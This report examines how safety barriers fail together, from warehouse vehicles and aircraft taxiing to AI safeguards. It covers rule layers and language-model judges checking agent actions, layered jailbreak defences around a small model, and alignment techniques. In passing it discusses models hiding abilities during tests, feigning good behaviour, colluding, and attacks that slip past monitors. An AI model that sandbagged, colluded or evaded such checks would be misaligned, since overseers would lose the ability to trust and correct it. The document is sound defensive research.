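|---|---|---|
| Detector | It misses at most 1 person in 100 | Tests on images from this warehouse |
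| Scanner | It fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000 | The speed limiter |
| Supervisor | The supervisor fails on at most 1 demand in 10 | No more than 30 alerts an hour |
| Interactions | The scanner fails on at most 1 in 250 of the demands the detector misses | Staged tests of situations the detector is known to miss |
| Interactions | No barrier can cancel another's stop | The design of the stop command |
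| Interactions | Worn brakes defeat all three barriers on at most 1 demand in 100,000 | Regular inspection |

The engineers measured how often the scanner fails on the kinds of demand that the detector misses, rather than assuming that the two devices fail independently. The scanner's failure rate on these demands was four times its overall rate. Apart from worn brakes, the two devices therefore fail together on at most 1/100 × 1/250 of demands, or 40 in a million.

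The engineers now replace the detector with a retrained version that misses 1 person in 200. Its module still supports the claim that the detector misses at most 1 in 100. If the contracts recorded only that claim, nobody would need to look at the other modules.

But the new detector also mistakes more crates for people, which raises the number of alerts from 25 to 45 an hour. This breaks the supervisor module's assumption about workload, so the engineers have to reopen that module even though only the number of alerts has changed in the control room.

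They also have to repeat the staged tests, because they chose the situations from the old detector's mistakes. Suppose the new detector fails on 1 in 200 demands, half as many as the old one, but misses some people in fog whom the old one would have detected. If the scanner fails on 1 in 50 of the demands that the new detector misses, the two devices fail together on 1/200 × 1/50 of demands, or 100 in a million, which is two and a half times the rate with the old detector.

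Three of the six claims therefore need new evidence. The engineers can keep the scanner's own claim, because it relies on the speed limiter and not on the detector. They can also keep the claim about worn brakes, and they can keep the claim about the stop command once they have checked that the new program sends the same commands.

This trace works only if the contract records that the staged tests used the old detector's list of missed people. Kelly's interface has a place for evidence borrowed from another module, but an engineer could easily borrow only the overall failure rate. For a learned component, the contract needs to record which cases the component misses as well as how many.

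### Linking the argument to measurements

Contracts help when engineers know that something has changed. But people may relax barriers gradually during operation, without any accident to show that the risk has risen. Denney and Pai (2024) call this "practical drift" in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* and propose detecting it by linking a safety case to measurements from the system in use.

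The safety case starts from a safety architecture, a set of connected bow-tie diagrams. The underlying model assigns a probability to each threat, or initiating cause, and to each barrier working, then calculates the probability of the consequences. In the written argument, engineers work backwards through the diagrams, from consequences to causes. They argue that a consequence is acceptably unlikely because its causes are, and that those causes are acceptable because the barriers work and the threats are no more frequent than stated. They attach an indicator to each of these claims, such as "no more than two failures in ten taxi operations".

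Denney and Pai's example is an aircraft that taxis using a neural network similar to TaxiNet. One threat is that the runway markings are obscured. A barrier should then disengage the network, but it failed in 8 of 32 flight tests, so its estimated probability of working is 24/32, or 0.75. To clear the runway faster, operators later let the aircraft drift further before the barrier acts. In the next ten taxi operations the barrier fails four times to meet its original requirement. Adding these results to the tests gives

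(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 0.71.

The four failures also raise the estimated probability of obscured markings from 0.05 to 0.067. With both new values in the model, the probability that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. The risk stays in the same broad category, so the change might look acceptable. When the operators relax the emergency braking as well, the probability rises to about 24 in 100,000 and exceeds the approved level, even if no aircraft has left the runway.

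These numbers, which Denney and Pai offer as illustrations, need some correction. Most of the factor of 1.49 comes from the new estimate for obscured markings, because the barrier's failure probability rose only from 0.25 to 0.29. The two updates also conflict. The calculation counts six successes for the barrier, which implies that the markings were obscured in all ten operations, but it adds only four such occasions to the threat estimate. Correcting either number would make the increase in risk larger.

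The limit of two failures in ten is also too strict to detect drift reliably. A barrier that still worked exactly 75 per cent of the time would exceed the limit in 47 per cent of samples of ten. A longer record would give fewer false alarms, but engineers would have to wait longer for a warning.

In the example, each indicator tracks a single barrier or event. For the warehouse vehicle, the engineers would also need an indicator for joint failures. Denney and Pai also leave out, for now, changes to the architecture itself, such as replacing a barrier. The engineers would still have to trace the effects of a replacement through the contracts.

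### Guidance from York

Researchers at the University of York have published three connected sets of guidance for AI and autonomous systems. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), covers the whole system and provides argument templates for eight stages, from defining where the system will operate to verifying it.

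SACE addresses interactions in several places. At each level of the design, engineers must look for ways the system could cause harm even though it meets all its safety requirements, and they must repeat this analysis after changing the design to remove a hazard. They also need to make redundant parts diverse. Hawkins and colleagues warn about handing control to a human operator, who may be out of practice and usually has to take over in difficult conditions. An operator who does not understand what the system is doing may override it when it is behaving safely.

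The guidance leaves developers to make much of the argument about how barriers interact. Hawkins and colleagues assume that an existing safety process looks for common-cause failures throughout development, but they do not describe that process. They want a monitor to be independent of the parts it checks, yet allow it to use the same inputs, so one dirty lens could affect both. SACE also does not explicitly cover several autonomous systems working together, so the operator of a vehicle fleet would need an additional argument.

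In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) present AMLAS, a six-stage method for assuring the safety of a learned component. It covers the component's requirements, data, training, testing and deployment, and developers repeat the deployment stage whenever they update the component. The argument depends on the explicit assumption that the wider safety process has given the component the right requirements. AMLAS does not cover testing the complete system.

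An example in the paper shows why that assumption matters. A car's object detector must recognise stop signs in 95 per cent of the video frames taken within 80 metres of a sign. The car gets many frames of each sign, so an occasional miss should not matter. But if the 95 per cent is an average over all signs, a detector could meet the requirement by recognising 19 out of 20 signs in every frame and never recognising the other one. To rule this out, the system's designers need a requirement on how misses cluster as well as how often they occur.

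The assumption can also prove wrong in use. Paterson and colleagues report that developers applied AMLAS to a tool that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. During deployment, they found that the tool could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. Nobody had identified this hazard during design, so they had to reconsider the original hazard analysis.

The BIG argument of Habli and colleagues combines this work in one modular safety case. The module on the system is based on SACE, and the module on AI models built for a particular purpose is based on AMLAS. Above them is an ethical argument about who benefits from the system and who bears its risks. Another module covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The modules are templates, so developers have to supply the details and evidence for each system.

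### Safety cases for frontier AI

A safety case normally concerns a stated use, but developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, do not know all the products in which other companies will use their models. They have therefore concentrated on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Habli and colleagues suggest that such a capability can be viewed as a common-cause failure, since it creates a risk whatever product contains the model.

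In their template for general-purpose models, the developer takes each capability in turn and argues either that it cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk enough. The safety case also needs a premise about combinations of capabilities. In Spera's model, two capabilities can each be safe and still produce a forbidden one together, so the separate arguments could all be correct and still fail to cover the danger.

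The argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability and the argument that its safeguards are adequate can also share a weakness. A developer may use the same tests to show that a model cannot carry out a cyberattack and to decide how strong its safeguards need to be. If the model hides its abilities during those tests, both arguments fail. Putting the arguments in separate modules would not help unless the contract between the modules recorded that both rely on the same tests.

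Habli and colleagues note that templates for frontier safety cases are at an early stage and have not had independent scrutiny. They cite the UK AI Security Institute's view that such cases should cover more than the technical system. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) still describe the debate over these safety cases as "nascent".

### Leveson's objection

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that safety is a property of the whole system. It depends on how the parts interact, so engineers cannot assemble it from reliable parts. Engineers who start by asking how each part could fail will miss accidents in which every part works as specified.

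NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander in this way in December 1999. Sensors in the spacecraft's legs were supposed to detect the landing so that the software could switch off the engines. Investigators thought it most likely that the sensors produced a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent, and that the software stored this signal and cut the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers knew the sensors could produce such signals, but the software's requirements did not properly account for them.

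Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. It treats safety as a problem of control and has four steps:

1. Identify the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands and what information comes back.
3. For each command, ask when it would be unsafe to give it or leave it out, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to apply it for too long or too short a time.
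4. Work out how each unsafe command could arise, including when nothing has broken.

For the warehouse vehicle, an analyst might write in the third step that the scanner does not command a stop when a person is ahead. The scanner might be broken, or it might ignore the person because of an entry in the list of fixtures. The analyst can trace that entry back to the three changes that together made the list dangerous, instead of testing every combination of changes. This works only if the analyst has included the list in the control structure.

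Leveson and John Thomas claim in their *STPA Handbook* (2018) that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA found all the same causes of accidents and many more. They developed and promote the method, so independent comparisons carry more weight. Sulaman and colleagues (2019) applied STPA and failure mode and effects analysis, which examines how each part can fail, to the same collision-avoidance system. They found similar results overall. STPA also does not estimate probabilities, so it can identify a conflict between two barriers but not how often the conflict will injure someone.

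### The case for modules

Those who divide safety cases agree with much of Leveson's objection. Kelly writes that safety is not a "sum of parts" property, and insists that some part of the safety case must address interactions. He also quotes a British defence standard's concession that nobody can argue for the safety of software in isolation. But one person can rarely write the safety case for a large system, and the work often crosses company boundaries. Since people will divide the work anyway, Kelly wants them to record the dependencies between the parts.

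This is a good reason to use modules, but engineers cannot write the interaction module just by combining the claims in the other modules. On the Mars lander, a contract could have required the software to ignore signals from the unfolding legs, but only if somebody had first connected the sensors' known behaviour with the software's task. STPA is one way to look for such connections, and modules are a way to record them and assign responsibility for them. The two approaches are compatible, provided that somebody analyses the whole system before dividing up the argument.

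There is less evidence that modules save effort. Kelly explains why they should let teams work in parallel and limit the work after a change, but he reports no measurements of time saved or hazards missed. In the warehouse example, the engineers kept three of six claims because of the dependencies we chose. They would have saved much less work if most modules had relied on the detector.

Several organisations can each accept a safety case without any of them making sure that it is complete, as happened with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod. In 2006 one of these aircraft caught fire in flight, probably after leaking fuel reached a hot-air pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the company preparing the safety case had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified". The other organisations involved did not catch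 the problem, and people widely assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service must be safe. The Nimrod's safety case was not modular in Kelly's sense, so the accident does not show that contracts fail.

A company could test the value of contracts the next time it replaces a component. Its engineers would first use the contracts to predict which claims need new evidence, then retest the whole system anyway. The claims that needed no new evidence would show how much work the modules save, and any problem outside the predicted claims would reveal a dependency missing from the contracts.

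## Measured dependence between AI safeguards

Developers are starting to write safety cases for frontier AI models. Like the warehouse vehicle's interaction module, these cases need evidence of how often one safeguard fails on the demands that another has missed. Hardly anyone had measured this for AI safeguards before 2026. The first results cover filters around a chatbot and checks on an agent's actions, and researchers have made similar measurements on programs written by AI models.

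### A rule layer and four AI judges

An AI agent with access to a company's computers can delete a database or publish a password in one step, so developers often check each action before the agent carries it out. A rule layer searches the text of the action for forbidden patterns. A judge is a language model that reads the action and gives a verdict. Developers use both, hoping that their failure probabilities multiply.

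Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this on 1,119 written examples of agent actions. Of these, 560 were labeled dangerous enough to block, 379 harmless and 180 deserving a warning. The rule layer had 174 rules. Three of the four judges were Anthropic's Claude models Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and the fourth was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to the operator's records. Yang hid the human-written description of each action from the judges because it often revealed the threat.

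Each safeguard could allow an action, warn about it, block it or refer it to a person. The following figures count a dangerous action as missed if the safeguard allowed it or only warned about it:

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

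The rule layer and Opus failed together about as often as independent safeguards would. The two judges, Opus and Haiku, failed together nearly five times as often as independent safeguards would. Of the 59 dangerous actions that Opus missed, Haiku also missed 29, and the rule layer missed 7.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

The earlier formula gives a correlation of about 0.43 between the two judges' failures, but this doesn't measure how much protection the second judge adds. Yang therefore converts the joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers, all with the same miss rate, that would let through as many dangerous actions as the real safeguards.

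For the common miss rate, Yang uses the geometric mean g of the real safeguards' miss rates, which for two safeguards is the square root of their product. If n independent layers each miss a share g, they all miss a share gⁿ. Setting this equal to the measured joint miss rate P and solving for n gives

n = ln P / ln g.

For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.1054 and P is 0.0518, so n = (−2.96)/(−2.25) = 1.32, which means the second judge adds about a third of a layer. For the rule layer and Opus, g is 0.119 and P is 0.0125, so n = 2.06, slightly more than two independent layers.

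When two safeguards fail together as often as they can, n equals 1 only if they have the same miss rate. If the rates differ, g is higher than the lower rate, and the joint miss rate cannot exceed that lower rate, so the minimum n is above 1. For the rule layer and Opus the minimum is 1.06, so the difference from 1 hardly matters.

The floor matters a great deal when one safeguard is weak. Yang also tested a list of 50 forbidden patterns that missed 85.7 per cent of dangerous actions. Pairing it with a judge that misses 10.5 per cent gives g = 0.30 and a floor of 1.87, so the pair would look like almost two layers even if the list never caught anything the judge missed. An n close to 2 is therefore impressive only if the floor is well below 2.

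The next table uses a stricter count, which treats an action referred to a person as missed:

| Safeguards | Missed by all, of 560 | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges (six pairs) | 27–53 | 1.22–1.44 | 1.02–1.17 |
| Three Claude judges | 32 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rule layer and one judge (four pairs) | 7–14 | 1.86–2.09 | 1.01–1.09 |
| Rule layer and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

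On this count, the rule layer with any one judge missed fewer dangerous actions than all four judges together. The last row is based on only two joint misses, so its true value could plausibly be between about 2.1 and 3.8.

### Models from different companies

Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce their dependence in Yang's test. Yang paired a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek with each of the four other judges on 431 of the dangerous actions. These pairs gave between 1.26 and 1.34 equivalent layers on the stricter count, about the same as two Claude models. The pairs with GPT-5.5 did slightly better, at 1.34 to 1.44, but nobody had recorded exactly which version of that model gave the verdicts or how the operator had prompted it.

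Programs written by different models show a similar pattern, although mixing models helped more in this case. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 224 programming problems, in five programming languages and with three styles of instruction. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests both failed with the number expected by chance.

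Programs by different models shared fewer failures than programs by the same model, but still far more than chance would produce. When Nogueira and colleagues combined the programs' outputs by voting, groups of five raised the share of problems solved completely from 88 to 91 per cent on average. This was 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have brought, which implies that independent programs would have reached roughly 95 per cent. When one model wrote all the programs in a group, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of the possible improvement. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the style of instruction.

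The team also read the faulty programs and found that programs that failed different tests often contained the same underlying mistake. Counting shared test failures can therefore make two programs look more different than they are.

The comparison with chance also assumes that all tests are equally hard, so some of the overlap may arise only because some tests are harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Nogueira and colleagues reduced this problem by analysing ordinary tests and edge cases separately, but tests within each group still differ in difficulty.

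Voting can still be useful when failures are dependent. When Ron and colleagues repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment, 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs got all of a million inputs right by majority vote.

### Accuracy and added protection

Developers usually choose a safeguard by its accuracy when tested alone, which can mislead them about how much it would add to other safeguards. On the stricter count in Yang's data, the rule layer missed 13.9 per cent of dangerous actions by itself and the judges missed 13.3 per cent on average, so an accuracy test would rate them about equal. Yang also took each of the four possible groups of three judges and counted the dangerous actions that all three missed but a further safeguard would catch. Summed over the four groups, the rule layer caught 86 and a fourth judge caught 22.

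Improving one safeguard can also add nothing to what the safeguards catch together. An extra pack of rules for cloud computing reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent, but the number of newly caught actions stayed at 86. Nearly all the actions the pack caught came from one collection of examples, and all four judges had already caught every one of those. By contrast, the list of 50 patterns caught 9 actions that three judges had missed, despite its miss rate of 85.7 per cent.

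This is a single pack of rules, and Yang warns against concluding that extra rules are always redundant. But the result suggests that it is better to write them by starting from the actions that the existing judges miss.

### Counting a referral to a person

GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person, more than any other safeguard. If a referral counts as a catch, it missed only 1.4 per cent of dangerous actions and was by far the most accurate judge. If a referral counts as a miss, its miss rate was 9.8 per cent, close to that of Opus.

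Yang reports that this choice reversed five conclusions, and that counting referrals as catches favoured GPT-5.5 every time:

- It looked much more accurate than the other judges.
- Its failures looked less closely tied to theirs.
- It appeared to catch 21 actions that the three Claude judges had missed, although it had only referred 8 of them.
- Mixing judges from different companies seemed to help about twice as much as it did on the stricter count.
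- On one collection, pairs with the rule layer beat pairs of judges by a statistically significant margin in only 6 of 12 comparisons, instead of all 12.

"Reversed" is too strong for some of these, because the benefit of mixing companies shrank but did not disappear. Still, a developer choosing a fourth judge could easily have been misled.

The right count depends on what the person does with a referral, and Yang had no data on human reviewers. If reviewers failed on 1 referral in 10, like the warehouse supervisor, GPT-5.5 and the reviewers would together miss about 13 of the 560 actions, or 2.3 per cent. That calculation assumes that referred actions are no harder for people to judge than other actions, which seems unlikely. Reviewers may also become less careful if the judge refers many harmless actions.

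### How far Yang's result reaches

Yang's tests used fixed examples, and nobody was trying to defeat the safeguards. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. The near-independence of the rule layer and the judges therefore doesn't show how they would perform against someone looking for actions that both would miss.

The rules also did better on the two of the three collections that the developers had used to improve them. The developers had tuned the rules on one and added more after finding gaps with the other. The rule layer missed about 6 per cent of dangerous actions on those two collections, but 46 of 87, or 53 per cent, on the third, which covers cloud services, databases and similar systems. Yang wrote the software that contains the rule layer, and all three collections came from the same project.

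Yang therefore ran the rule layer and the Claude judges on 558 risky commands collected by another team. Every safeguard missed most of them. Each pair of safeguards was scored on a scale where 0 means they fail together as often as possible and 1 means they fail independently. The rule layer paired with a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49, and pairs of judges scored between 0.11 and 0.19. The rule layer and a judge still complemented each other better than two judges did, but their failures were no longer close to independent.

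Pooling the original collections also hides some dependence. When Yang compared results only within the same collection, every pairing of a rule layer with a judge showed a stronger tendency to fail together than in the pooled data, though none of the tendencies was strong enough to rule out chance.

Before collecting the final set of verdicts, Yang set a test for independence. To pass, the odds that a judge misses an action had to change by less than a factor of two, in either direction, when the rule layer has missed it. No pair reliably passed. Three of the four pairs had too few joint misses to pass even if their failures had been perfectly independent. All four passed a looser test, but Yang rejected it because two judges that clearly failed together also passed. The pair in the first table had seven joint misses in 560, which is compatible with a true rate of about 0.5 to 2.6 per cent,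 so its joint miss rate could be nearly twice what independence predicts.

The judges can also change without notice. Yang requested one version of Opus, but another version answered 50 of the 112 batches of examples, and for 36 of those, only a field in each call's log showed the change. In a later run with fixed versions, an older Sonnet missed 21 dangerous actions and a newer one missed 95, but the number of equivalent layers hardly changed. A safety case that relies on a judge's own miss rate would therefore need a contract that names the exact version and someone to check the logs.

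### Three questions about joint failure

Studying an attacker who adapts raises the problem of what "failing together" means. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and tested them with 100 harmful requests. The safeguards included a filter for unnatural text, a guard model that classifies requests and answers, and two probes that look for signs of harm in the model's internal activity. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that a joint-failure figure might answer:

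1. If an attacker prepares separately for each safeguard, do the same harmful requests get past both?
2. Do both safeguards fail on the same input?
3. How often does an attacker get past all the safeguards running together?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, a burglar who has a key to each of two locks, but no key that fits both, can open either lock alone but cannot get through a door that requires one key to turn both. The correlation formula and Yang's measurements both concern the second question.

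On the second question, Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the safeguards on 800 shared inputs and found two with a correlation of exactly 1. These two matched because neither had blocked anything, so both passed on whatever the unprotected model answered. Their correlation is therefore not evidence that they had the same blind spot. Four of the seven safeguards changed the outcome for almost none of these inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend including the unprotected model in every such comparison.

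To see whether the first question can predict the third, they counted the requests that had got past every safeguard separately, then attacked the assembled set:

| Safeguards | Predicted from separate tests | Measured together | Best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |

Without any safeguard, 74 per cent of the attempts succeeded. The prediction for the six safeguards uses the record of which requests each one let through, so it does not assume independence. It was still ten percentage points too low. With the guard model included, too few attempts succeeded to test the prediction.

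The discrepancy was larger for harmless requests. Of 100 such requests, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard when each was tested alone. The assembled set refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Some safeguards alter the request or the model's instructions, so the model and the later safeguards no longer work with the original text. As with the conflicting barriers on the vehicle, testing each safeguard alone could not have revealed these additional refusals.

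A safeguard's failure probability also depends on who is attacking. The guard model let through 3 per cent of attempts in the main test but 19 per cent of those from a different automated attacker, even though that attacker had about a thirtieth as many tries. The warehouse engineers can estimate how often fog occurs, but an attacker can choose the conditions under which a safeguard is weakest.

### Hard cases or a shared weakness

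Two safeguards may fail together because some cases are hard for any safeguard, or because the two share a weakness, for example from similar training. Either cause can produce the same joint failure rate, but the remedies differ. If two language-model judges share a weakness from their training, a judge trained on different material should help. A third model will add little if the cases are hard for every language model, and the developer then needs a check that doesn't rely on one.

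To test whether safeguards share a weakness, Alotaibi and Ahmed first measured how closely attack results agree when there are no safeguards. They ran the same automated test against the unprotected model three times and recorded which of the 100 requests succeeded each time. The correlation between pairs of runs averaged 0.62 because some requests succeed against the model more easily than others.

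Correlations between pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard model, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Five of the fifteen pairs were above 0.62, by at most 0.026, while the three baseline values differed by up to 0.094. The pairs are not independent, but comparison with the baseline gives no sign that any pair fails together more than the requests alone would explain. Without that comparison, a correlation of 0.6 would look like strong evidence of a common flaw.

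This comparison is limited because five of the six safeguards barely changed the attacker's success rate, so their records closely resemble the unprotected model's. The sixth, the guard model, was effective, but it failed too rarely for its correlations to mean much. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that the method works best on weak safeguards. Their study also used only two small, older models.

Adjusting for the difficulty of each request, measured by how often it succeeded against the unprotected model, removed 71 per cent of the average correlation between the safeguards. A statistical model in which the safeguards share only the difficulty of the requests reproduced 83 per cent of the correlation. On a second model, Llama-2, which refuses harmful requests far more readily, the adjustment removed only 34 per cent. The share explained by difficulty therefore depends on the model and the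 set of requests, so the 71 per cent figure can't be assumed to hold elsewhere.

A baseline of this kind cannot explain why Yang's judges failed together, because every dangerous action in that study would have gone ahead without a safeguard. The unprotected agent therefore has no pattern of successes and failures to compare. Actions can still vary in how hard they are to recognise as dangerous, which Yang estimated from the number of other safeguards that also missed each one. When the estimate used only the other two judges, difficulty explained 54 or 62 per cent of the judges' excess joint failures, depending on how referrals were counted. When it also included the rule layer, the figures fell to 32 and 48 per cent. Yang concludes that the data cannot establish how much of the excess is due to difficulty, and that the remainder should not be treated as proof of a shared mechanism.

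Yang also checked whether disguised commands might fool all the judges at once. The judges jointly missed disguised commands less often than plain ones, although no pair had more than three such joint misses.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) suggests a more direct test for a shared origin when one model writes software and another reviews it. The two may have learned from the same public code even if different companies built them. The test compares the reviewer's miss rate on the writer's flaws with its miss rate on flaws from an independent source. If the reviewer misses 40 per cent of the writer's flaws and 20 per cent of the others, the ratio is 2, whereas independence would give 1. A high ratio could still mean that the writer's flaws are hard for any reviewer to find, so the experiment needs a second, unrelated reviewer. If that reviewer also misses 40 per cent of the writer's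 flaws, difficulty is the better explanation. The paper proposes testing different kinds of reviewer but reports no results.

### Alignment techniques that share failure conditions

Besides placing safeguards around a model, developers use alignment techniques to try to make the model itself behave safely. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether these techniques would fail together.

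Dung and Mai compare seven techniques:

- **Human feedback**: people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.
- **AI feedback**: another model gives the ratings, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training**: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
- **Debate**: two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
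- **Representation engineering**: researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty, and adjust them.
- **Iterated amplification**: a person divides a hard task among weaker models, and a new model learns from the combined result.
- **Scientist AI**: a proposed system that explains and answers questions but does not pursue goals.

They then consider seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

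| Condition | Techniques judged vulnerable | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to feign good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
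| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training causes wider misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging an answer is no easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have exactly the same weaknesses in this table, and human feedback differs from them only on collusion. These three are the techniques that Dung and Mai consider cheap to adopt, so they think relying on these alone is very risky. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because only the last of the six technical conditions would make both fail. But nobody has shown that debate works in practice, or that developers can combine it with current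 training methods.

All of this rests on the judgement of Dung and Mai, who argued each entry from the literature and from how the technique is meant to work, and who call their analysis exploratory. Some entries could easily change. In their table, they mark iterated amplification as not prone to early deception or collusion, but in their text they write that it may be prone to both. If the text is right, the technique has four weaknesses instead of two, which undermines their view that it is among the most promising in theory.

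Techniques that share a failure condition may also fail together only some of the time when that condition occurs. Both of the warehouse's person detectors were vulnerable to fog, but they failed together on only a quarter of the foggy demands. Dung and Mai count a condition as a weakness if it gives a technique any non-negligible chance of failing, so their table does not show whether two techniques that share a weakness would fail together a quarter of the time or always.
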